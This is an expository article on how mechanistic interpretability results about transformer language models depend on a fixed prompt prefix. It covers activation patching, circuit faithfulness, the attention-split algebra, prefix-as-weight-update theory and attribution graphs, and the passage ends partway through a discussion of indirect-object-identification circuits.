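# Interpretability Findings That Depend on a Fixed Prompt Prefix

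## What it means to hold part of a prompt fixed

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and predicts what comes next. Most prompts end with a query, which the model must answer or continue. The prompt prefix is everything before the query, which can include worked examples, an instruction, an earlier conversation, or a system prompt (standing directions that a developer places ahead of a user's words). The prefix can determine the answer. Given only "Egypt →", a model might produce almost anything, but given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Egypt →", it will very likely produce "Cairo". It will probably do the same if the instruction "Name the capital of the country" replaces the three examples.

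In-context learning means doing a task that only the prompt specifies, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Each worked example in the prompt is a demonstration, and a prompt with three of them is a three-shot prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses "in-context learning" in a broader sense, to mean that a model's predictions improve as the text before them gets longer. The first, few-shot sense has drawn more attention from researchers, and it is the one that applies to the Egypt prompt.

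Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Most experiments instead use a few hundred or a few thousand prompts that share a set of demonstrations, a system prompt or a sentence template. They yield a prefix-conditional finding, which is a claim about the model's internals that researchers have shown only for inputs with one prefix or one kind of prefix. Finding out whether the claim holds after a different prefix takes a separate experiment.

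Interpretations can also depend on the choice of dataset, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues warned early on in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They collected the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an older language model. Neuron 221 of the last layer seemed to stand for song titles in one dataset, dated historical events in a second and something else in a third. The neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets, and the team advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

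### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

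$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and $f_i^{l}$ is what its feed-forward network contributes. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so every position carries a running sum through the layers, called the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

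The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head at position $i$ gives a weight to each position up to and including $i$, with the weights summing to one, and uses these weights to mix information from those positions. Because a head cannot use later positions, nothing the model computes at "Paris" in the Egypt prompt can depend on "Egypt", while the computation at the last arrow can use the whole prompt.

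Under this rule, prompts with the same prefix have the same internal vectors at every position in it, whatever the query is. The content of a prefix can influence the answer only through what heads at later positions take from it. A simple example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so a text containing A B, and later A again, tends to continue with B. The head has nothing to copy if the prefix contains no earlier A.

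### Circuits, interventions and probes

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the task has no formal definition in circuit research. It is a human idea, such as "give the capital", and researchers represent it with a dataset of prompts and answers. If every prompt in that dataset opens with three demonstrations, the resulting "capital circuit" is a circuit for giving capitals after three demonstrations, although its name omits that condition.

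Ablation means disabling a component, for instance by replacing its output with zero or its average over many prompts. If ablating a head stops the model from answering "Cairo", that head mattered for this prompt.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved version. Suppose the first prompt ends in "Egypt →" and the second in "Peru →". If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second moves the answer from Lima towards Cairo, that head carries information about which country is in the query.

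A patching experiment can detect only what differs between its two prompts, so a constant prefix can hide components as well as limit where the result applies. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country. The swap exposes components that handle the person, but not those that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. In the Egypt and Peru runs the demonstrations are identical, so a head that detects from them that the task is about capitals would have much the same output both times. Patching it would change next to nothing, even if the answer depended on it entirely. To find such heads, an experimenter has to vary the demonstrations. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for country-capital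 pairs and other tasks by comparing prompts with correct demonstrations to prompts with shuffled answers.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when the researcher disables everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues compute it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit's components ablated as well. Say the full model prefers Cairo to Lima by 5 units, the fully ablated model by 1 and the circuit by 4.2. Faithfulness is then 3.2 divided by 4, or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, but nothing confines the score to the range from 0 to 1: a circuit can outdo the full model or do worse than the ablated one.

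A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether the queried country is in Africa or whether a statement is true. Probing involves no intervention, so it establishes less than methods that intervene on the model. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, note that probing does not distinguish information that later components use from information that is merely present. A probe could read "Africa" correctly after every prefix, even those after which the model does not use the fact.

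### Why researchers keep the prefix constant

One good reason to hold part of a prompt fixed is to make scores comparable across prompts. Researchers measure a connection's importance over a dataset by averaging its scores on the individual prompts. If those scores belong to particular token positions, position 9 has to mean the same thing in every prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual solutions. Full alignment generates the whole dataset from one template, so that all prompts have the same length and each position has the same role. Partial alignment allows several templates but requires certain key tokens, such as a repeated name, to appear in all of them.

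Researchers can also ignore positions, but then a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can cancel out when its scores are summed. Haklay and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still widely used in circuit research. When they switched from a scoring method that avoids such cancellation to one that allows it, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data. They propose a looser remedy, in which researchers label spans of text by role ("subject", "year") and let the spans vary in length. Current software still tends to use strict alignment. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, makes the two prompts in each pair the same length in tokens because some of its methods subtract activations position by position.

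Keeping the prefix constant also makes differences in the result easier to explain. If two prompts differ only in "Egypt" and "Peru", only that swap can account for a difference in the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) favours such swaps, which leave the altered prompt as ordinary as the original. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow variations for exploring what a component does, but a wide range of prompts, varying everything the hypothesis mentions, for confirming it. Changes to the prefix belong in the confirming step.

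Researchers also choose prompts on which the model performs reliably, because a circuit for a behaviour that appears only occasionally would be hard to interpret. Todd and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer first. Bakalova and colleagues chose five tasks, including country-capital, on which Google's Gemma-2 2B reached between 88% and 100% accuracy. This selection is sensible, but it further limits a finding that already covers only one format to the cases where the model succeeds.

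### Three grades of fixing

"The same prefix" can mean quite different things. In the running example:

- Identical tokens: every prompt opens with France, Japan and Kenya in that order, and only the queried country changes.
- One template with varied contents: every prompt has three demonstrations with the same arrows and commas, but the countries in them differ from prompt to prompt.
- One kind of prompt: the number of demonstrations, the punctuation and the wording may all vary, but every prompt teaches the task by demonstration and none by instruction.

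A result from prompts with identical opening tokens might depend on any feature of those tokens, even Kenya coming last or the prefix having a certain length. Varying the countries removes the concern about Kenya but not the one about the arrow. The separator may matter, since two studies that used different ones reached different results. Bakalova and colleagues, who used a punctuation mark, built altered prompts in which random words replaced every country and capital while the separators stayed the same. They found that cutting the connections through the separators within and between demonstrations did little harm, and concluded that those tokens need only indicate that the template is present. Earlier, Cho and colleagues, who used the word "label", had found that cutting similar connections hurt performance. Bakalova and colleagues caution that both results may be right for their own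 template.

Varying the format as well would settle that, but it would not show whether a model given a written instruction works the same way.

### Changing the prefix, or changing everything

Tests of whether a finding carries over also differ in how much of the prompt they change. A prefix-only change replaces the prefix and keeps every token of the query. For example, the instruction replaces the three demonstrations, and "Egypt →" stays. A whole-prompt change rewrites the query too, for instance as "Which city is the capital of Egypt?" If a circuit fails on the rewritten question, the cause could be the missing demonstrations, the new word order, or the model answering at a question mark instead of an arrow, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

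Many published tests change the whole prompt. Rai and colleagues built variants of a task by adding a person to a story, turning active sentences into passive ones, or replacing names with single letters. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared sentence templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Both groups asked whether a task has a single circuit, and their designs suit that question, but the results provide only indirect evidence about prefixes.

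The best example of changing only the prefix comes from a small artificial task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained ten four-layer transformers on prompts that opened with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find where the query appeared earlier in the prompt and answer with the token that followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Two prompts could therefore differ only in the first token and have different right answers. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised table on feed-forward networks.

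Makou and colleagues then extracted circuits from the six models. Two circuits for the same rule, found on different samples, shared 79% of their combined connections. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So one token at the front of a prompt can determine which parts of a transformer the model uses. However, these models had to learn two separate rules, and the experiment does not show how often a similar effect occurs in a model trained on ordinary text.

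### Four readings of a finding that fails

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for capitals using prompts that begin with three demonstrations, then tests it on prompts that begin with a written instruction, and it fails. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

With a new prefix, the mechanism may still be in the weights but inactive, so the behaviour disappears. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on queries it answered correctly after ten demonstrations. Its average accuracy over six tasks fell to 39.1% when they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, and to 5.5% when they removed the demonstrations. When a circuit "fails" on prompts like these, there is no behaviour left for it to explain, so the first thing to check is whether the model still does the task.

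Alternatively, the same parts may be at work with different strengths. Wu and colleagues observed this in GPT-2 small and the similarly small Pythia-160M with the template held constant. Where a model favored the right answer more strongly, the connections that mattered most contributed much more, and the minor ones only slightly more. Methods that keep only the highest-scoring connections can make such a shift look like a change in which connections are involved, when a connection falls from just above the cut-off to just below it.

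Under the new prefix, the model may still answer "Cairo" but use different components to do so, as in the experiment with the two cues. This reading most damages a general claim about how the model does a task, and people tend to favor it when a circuit does not transfer. But a failed transfer is not enough to support it. Ablating the old circuit under the new prefix should also have little effect on performance, and some other set of components should turn out to be necessary. However, Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over part of a head's work when a researcher disables it, so an ablation can make a component look dispensable even when the model normally relies on it.

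Finally, only the measurement may have changed. Faithfulness is a ratio, so when its denominator is small, a small miss can change the score a lot. If the full model's preference for Cairo is 4 units above the ablated baseline and the circuit misses it by 0.3, the score is off by less than 0.08. If a new prefix leaves the full model only 0.1 above the baseline, the same miss puts the score off by 3. Wu and colleagues found more extreme cases. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections scored within 0.27 of perfect, while larger circuits, which should have done better, were off by as much as 80. The worst scores generally came from sentences on which the full model had almost no preference, and the absolute gap between circuit and model on those sentences tended to be small.

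Overlap between circuits can also be misleading. In their main experiment, Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a copying task three times, each time from a new sample of the same kind of input. In their largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples as on its own. Two circuits found under different prefixes could therefore differ that much even if the prefix had no effect, and extracting only one circuit per prefix can't show whether the prefix caused the difference.

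## What a fixed prefix does to the computation

An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (Every position has a query vector, so it is not the same thing as the query at the end of a prompt.) The weight $w_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well $q_i$ matches $k_j$. The head's output is an average of the values under those weights:

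$$a_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The softmax operation exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the weights sum to one. Much of what theory can establish about a fixed prefix follows from this formula and the rule that heads cannot use later positions.

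### Storing the prefix's keys and values

Prompts with the same prefix have the same residual stream at every prefix position, and therefore the same keys and values there. Pustovit (2026) proves this in *Knowledge Packs* by induction over the layers. Before the first layer, the vector at a prefix position depends only on the token and its position. If two prompts have the same vectors at all prefix positions at some layer, heads at those positions mix the same values with the same weights. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so the vectors are also the same at the next layer. Software can therefore run the prefix once, store its keys and values for every layer, and reuse this key-value cache for Egypt, Peru or any other query.

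Pustovit tested this with 700 questions on two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models received the same background paragraphs either as prompt text or as a precomputed cache, and all 700 pairs of answers matched. But the tokens and their positions have to be the same in both versions. When Pustovit left out the markers that normally surround a system message, accuracy fell by 6.0 points on Qwen and 5.5 on Llama. Joining two caches whose positions both started at zero lowered accuracy by 6 points, and computing the second cache with the first already in place removed the loss.

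The prefix affects the answer only through the key-value cache, and all the information in that cache is also in the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that keys and values recomputed from the stream were bit-for-bit identical to the cached ones in every full-attention model tested.

In practice, rounding can break the equivalence, because runs with and without a cache add numbers in different orders, and the order can slightly change the sum when the numbers are 16-bit. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that this can change which tokens a model produces, and that switching to 32-bit numbers reduces the discrepancy to about $2.5\times10^{-8}$. Pustovit also used 16-bit numbers but saw no differing answers, so how often the error affects the output must depend on the set-up. A researcher who caches one prefix and recomputes another could mistake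 rounding error for a small effect of the prefix.

### Splitting a head's output in two

The formula for a head's output splits exactly into a part from the prefix and a part from the content, meaning the tokens after the prefix. Write $P$ for the prefix positions and $C$ for the content positions that the head can use. Following the algebra in *JevSpawn* (2026), let $Z_P$ be the total weight on the prefix, and let $a_P$ be the output that the head would have if it could use the prefix alone:

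$$Z_P=\sum_{j\in P} w_{ij},\qquad a_P=\frac{1}{Z_P}\sum_{j\in P} w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Define $Z_C$ and $a_C$ in the same way for the content. Then $Z_P a_P$ is the sum of weight times value over the prefix, and $Z_C a_C$ is the same sum over the content. Adding them gives the numerator of the full formula, and $Z_P+Z_C$ is its denominator, so

$$a_i=\lambda\,a_P+(1-\lambda)\,a_C,\qquad \lambda=\frac{Z_P}{Z_P+Z_C}$$

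The number $\lambda$ is the prefix's share of the head's attention. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derived this form for prefixes made of trained vectors. *Hydragen* (2024) uses the split to serve many users whose prompts share a prefix. It computes attention over the prefix for all of them in one batch, then combines the result with the attention over each user's own tokens.

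Suppose the content has two tokens, with weights 4 and 2. Without a prefix, their shares are 4/6 and 2/6, or 0.67 and 0.33. Adding a one-token prefix with weight 3 raises the total to 9, so the prefix takes 0.33 and the content tokens fall to 0.44 and 0.22. Both content tokens lose a third of their share, but the ratio between them stays 2 to 1.

If each value is a single number, 6 and 0 for the content tokens and 12 for the prefix, the output without the prefix is 4. With the prefix, it is one third of 12 plus two thirds of 4, or about 6.67. No weighting of the content values could produce this, because an average of 6 and 0 cannot exceed 6. So a prefix can give a head an output that no query could produce from the content tokens alone, even though those tokens keep their relative weights.

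The cache is the same for every query, but $\lambda$ depends on $q_i$, so the same prefix can dominate a head at the last arrow and have little effect at "Egypt". The amount of content also affects $\lambda$. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a long prefix can crowd out a short input and that a long input dilutes a short prefix. If the content weights in the example were 40 and 20, the prefix's share would be only 3/63, or about 5%.

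### Relative attention, in one layer and in the next

The unchanged ratio of 2 to 1 is an instance of a general result. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, write the attention from position $i$ to a content position $j$ as

$$A^{\text{prefix}}_{ij}=A_{ij}\,(1-\lambda_i)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention without the prefix. Every content position is multiplied by the same factor, so the prefix cannot change which of them gets the most. What it adds to the output is a bias. If the prefix has one token, the bias always points in the direction of that token's value, and the content affects only its size. A longer prefix allows a range of directions. The team found that models made little use of that range with trained prefixes, since attention across the prefix positions stayed nearly constant whatever the input was. Demonstrations probably leave more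 room for variation, because an induction head puts its weight on whichever earlier token fits the current one.

Adding a prefix lowers every content weight in a head even if nothing else about the head changes, so comparing attention maps fairly requires first rescaling the content weights to sum to one.

Petrov and colleagues mainly studied prefix-tuning, in which training finds the best vectors to place in front of the input at every layer while the model's own weights stay fixed. Any text prefix can be expressed as such vectors, so a text prefix can't do anything that a tuned prefix can't. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Accuracy on the new task was 85% after training all the weights and 0% after training only a prefix. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix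 could make it attend to the largest first.

Prefixes did much better at selecting among skills that a model already had. A second model was trained to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add one or add two, with no indication of which task applied, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model with the same training, a prefix also reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, which combines two existing skills, but only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which requires a new skill.

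All this holds exactly only when the layer's inputs are the same with and without the prefix. At the first layer they usually are, but some models, including GPT-2, add a vector for each token's absolute position, so a longer prefix shifts the content's positions and changes its inputs. Swapping in a prefix of equal length avoids this problem. From the second layer on, the content vectors include information that earlier heads added from the prefix, which changes their query vectors and keys.

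Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at position $i$ without the prefix, $\mu$ the value of a one-token prefix, and $H$ the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key matrices. Up to a scaling constant, the second layer's score for the pair $i,j$ becomes

$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu+\lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j+(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j$$

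Suppose $\lambda$ is one half everywhere, so each coefficient is one quarter. Two content tokens had scores $t_i^{\top}Ht_j$ of 2 and 1 without the prefix, so the last term now gives them 0.5 and 0.25. If $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ is 0 for the first token and 4 for the second, the third term adds 0 and 1. The other two terms are the same for both tokens and cancel in the softmax, which leaves scores of 0.5 and 1.25. The head now attends more to the second token than the first, reversing the order it had without the prefix.

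Wang and colleagues saw such changes in Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained prefixes for the model and compared its final-layer attention with and without them, leaving out the prefix tokens and rescaling the rest. The attention pattern over the real tokens changed markedly. They showed this for one example from each of two datasets, but a broader measurement supports it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the similarity between activations with and without a trained prefix (1 means identical) was 0.88 for a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 for 32 and 0.80 for 64.

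The limit on a single layer does not carry over to a whole model. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a proof that, with the right prefix vectors, a transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) lists similar results, including prompts that make a transformer imitate another neural network. We can learn little from such proofs about what a few demonstrations do in a trained language model. The 2025 survey notes that the proof it describes has no accompanying experiments and does not imply that training could find the prefixes. Petrov and colleagues tested mostly toy problems and left open how far the limits they found apply to large models.

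### A prefix as a change of weights

Another line of theory asks whether a prefix is equivalent to an edit of the model's weights. Take one transformer block, in which attention feeds into a feed-forward network whose first step is to multiply by a matrix $W$. Write $a$ for the attention output at a query token without the prefix and $a_P$ for the output at the same token with it (the whole output now, not only the prefix's part). Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, look for a change $\Delta W$ that makes the block behave, with no prefix present, as if the prefix were there:

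$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=W a_P$$

Provided that $a$ is not zero, this works:

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_P-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

This works because $a^{\top}a=\lVert a\rVert^{2}$, so multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a_P-a)$, and adding $Wa$ gives $Wa_P$. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Many other matrices also satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries and that it leaves the effect of $W$ unchanged on every vector perpendicular to $a$.

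In two dimensions, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are. Suppose the prefix changes the attention output at one query token from $(1,0)$ to $(1,2)$. The difference is $(0,2)$, so

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

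For another query token, the same prefix changes the output from $(0,1)$ to $(3,1)$. The patched matrix leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged, as if the prefix were absent, so this token needs its own update, with a 3 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere.

A single matrix with rows $(1,3)$ and $(2,1)$ gives the right result for both tokens, but it may fail for a third. Any matrix sends the sum of two vectors to the sum of their images, so this one would send a third token with output $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)+(3,1)=(4,3)$. The prefix need not move the token there, because softmax shares do not add up in this way. Dherin and colleagues show that in linear attention, a simplified variant without the softmax, the prefix's contribution reduces to one fixed matrix acting on the query vector. For ordinary transformers, they take the dependence on the token to suggest that no single fixed update can represent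 a prefix exactly.

The equivalence itself held up well in tests. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, outputs with the context present and outputs with patched weights agreed to about one part in a million. Two later papers extended the theory to more realistic models:

- Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, first posted in November 2025, cover Google's Gemma models and several other modern designs. In these the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network and joins the result at the end, so matching the network's input isn't enough. For Gemma they add a correction to the scale of the final normalisation step, and they patch a deep model layer by layer.
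- Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, posted in December, extend the formula to every token position and every block, with the usual arrangement of normalisation layers. Each position gets a different update, so in the Egypt prompt "Egypt" and the arrow after it would need different weights.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 3 1B, with prompts such as one asking for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt and recomputed the patch before each new token. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model produced the same token as the original every time. With a common 16-bit format, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a more stable version of the update raised that to 100%.

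Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tested patches that stay the same for all queries, fitting one update per instruction to a set of examples, again in Gemma 3 1B. Results varied widely by task. For adding and multiplying numbers, accuracy was 100% with either the patch or the instruction. For translating French words into English, it was 92.7% with the patch and 97.4% with the instruction, and for naming a country's capital, 47.6% with the patch and 79.0% with the instruction. When they used patches to teach a model made-up facts, performance dropped sharply if the questions followed a different template from the one used to compute the patch.

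Each fixed patch includes a vector, which is the average change the instruction makes to the attention output over the chosen examples. Mazzawi and colleagues point out that researchers already build many steering vectors in essentially this way. Their derivation shows that such an average is the best single approximation to a set of vectors that differ from token to token, but it does not establish how well the average fits tokens outside that set.

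Dherin and colleagues show that adding prefix tokens one by one gives a series of weight updates in the form of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, but they concede that any series of additive updates can be put in that form. They recover an ordinary training step exactly only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, though in their regression experiments the updates closely tracked those from actual training. The patched computation never takes place in the model, and infinitely many other patches would give the same output. The weight update therefore does not establish that in-context learning works by the model retraining itself on the demonstrations. Goldwaser and colleagues say explicitly that the equivalence does not show a transformer running such a learning algorithm.

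### Freezing attention for a single prompt

Attribution graphs hold something else constant. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced them to map how a model gets from one particular prompt to its next token. The nodes are mostly features, which are patterns of activity that usually have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word Sally" or "say a capital city". The team gets features by training a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks in which only a few units are active at a time. The edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones.

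Those contributions add up only if the interactions between features are linear. The softmax is not linear, so the team records the attention shares from the prompt under study and treats them, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, as constants. In the earlier example, the head's output would be 0.44 times the first content value plus 0.22 times the second plus 0.33 times the prefix's value. Doubling a value then doubles its contribution, and the graph can show exactly how much each token supplied. A correction for the substitute's errors makes its output match the original model's on that prompt.

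A frozen graph fixes every share, for prefix and query alike, so it is more restrictive than a cached prefix, whose share $\lambda$ can still vary with the query. If the query changes from Egypt to Peru, or the demonstrations change, the constants are out of date and the researcher needs a new graph. Even for the original prompt, matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by intervening on the underlying model. In one test, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of disabling the first. When they perturbed a layer, the graph's version of the model and the real model responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

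Freezing attention also hides one way a prefix can act. A prefix token can supply a value that a head copies, or it can change where heads attend, and the graph shows only the first. In a prompt that introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and leaves the model to complete the acronym NDAG, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to steer attention.

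For some prompts, most of what needs explaining is why attention heads attend where they do. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show why heads attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step of recognising that 1945 is correct.

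### Explaining where heads attend

Four months later, a follow-up from Anthropic filled part of this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before the softmax. The score multiplies the residual stream at the attending position by a matrix and then by the stream at the position it may attend to. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

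$$\text{score}=\sum_{m}\sum_{n} f_m^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,g_n$$

The $f_m$ are the features at the attending position, the $g_n$ are those at the other position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The full expression also has terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. Listing the largest terms shows which pairs of features made the head attend to that position. A second calculation divides each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it, so a researcher knows which heads to look at.

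For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads respond both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", only in the input to these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating the name and offered generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attend by default to options that carry a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the text suggests that a multiple-choice answer is due. Context therefore changes these heads' scores through features at the position where the model answers, as the two-layer formula allows.

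Kamath and colleagues also found heads that check whether two things agree. The model uses one set of heads to link "yellow" to "banana" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and another set when asked whether it is red. The same heads play similar roles for the sums 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23, which is some evidence of a mechanism shared across topics. However, all these prompts share a prefix, an instruction to answer yes or no, and differ only in the query. The team does not generally expect a head's role in the prompt under study to be its only one.

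The method explains attention scores, but a position's share of attention also depends on the scores at every other position. In the worked example, adding the prefix cut the first content token's share from 0.67 to 0.44 without changing its score. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores at all positions, but they have no automatic way to identify which other positions matter.

### What the formulas leave open

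Fixing a prefix $P$ turns the model into a function of the query, $g_P(x)=f(P,x)$. The model's weights and the prefix's cached keys and values define this function, and researchers can study it with any method they would use on the model itself. With another prefix $Q$, the same weights define a different function, $g_Q$. The theory does not determine whether the two functions use the same heads to reach an answer such as "Cairo".

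More algebra won't settle this, because the identities hold for every network and so can't show what a particular trained network has learned to do. The attention split holds for any head, and Dherin and colleagues note that their update exists for any weights, including those of a network before training.

Two of the small models described so far illustrate the difference. In Petrov and colleagues' four-task model, the attention layer seems to work on all four answers at once, whatever the prefix, and the prefix's bias determines which one the feed-forward network uses. In the two-cue models of Makou and colleagues, the prefix determined which components produced the output. The attention split describes both cases exactly, so it can't show which of them a language model resembles. Researchers have to intervene on the language model under both prefixes to find out.

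## Circuits tested on other versions of the same task

Much of the evidence comes from studies that extract a circuit from one version of a task and test it on another. These studies often use indirect object identification, in which the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the apple. The model can solve the task by detecting that John appears twice, which leaves Mary.

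In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which they had worked out by hand. In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Different attention heads handle different steps. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

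Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers now tend to use software. In the usual workflow, as Rai and colleagues describe it, the researcher collects prompts for the task, and the software scores every connection in the model by how much it affects the answer to each prompt. The software averages these scores over all the prompts, then adds connections to the circuit, highest-scoring first, until it reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. This always returns one circuit, however varied the prompts are, and no step checks whether the model handles them all the same way.

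### An early test on altered stories

If the three-step account is right, the circuit should fail when both names occur twice, because it would discard both. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by inserting "Mary was happy" just before the clause in which John gives something. A longer variant also includes "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice.

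GPT-2 small still preferred Mary, though less strongly. It gave her about 33 times John's probability on the original prompts, 8 times with one extra sentence, and 3 times with two. The original circuit's preference for Mary hardly weakened when the circuit was run on its own. Nainani and colleagues measured faithfulness as the circuit's preference for Mary divided by the model's (on a log scale, with no baseline subtracted). Faithfulness rose from 0.90 on the original prompts to 1.29 with one extra sentence and 2.59 with two, which means the circuit preferred Mary more strongly than the full model did on the longer prompts.

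The cause was the testing method, which isolates a circuit by replacing everything that travels along other paths with an average. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate token heads, so they can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit therefore discards "John" whatever the story contains. In the full model, one S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it focuses on "John".

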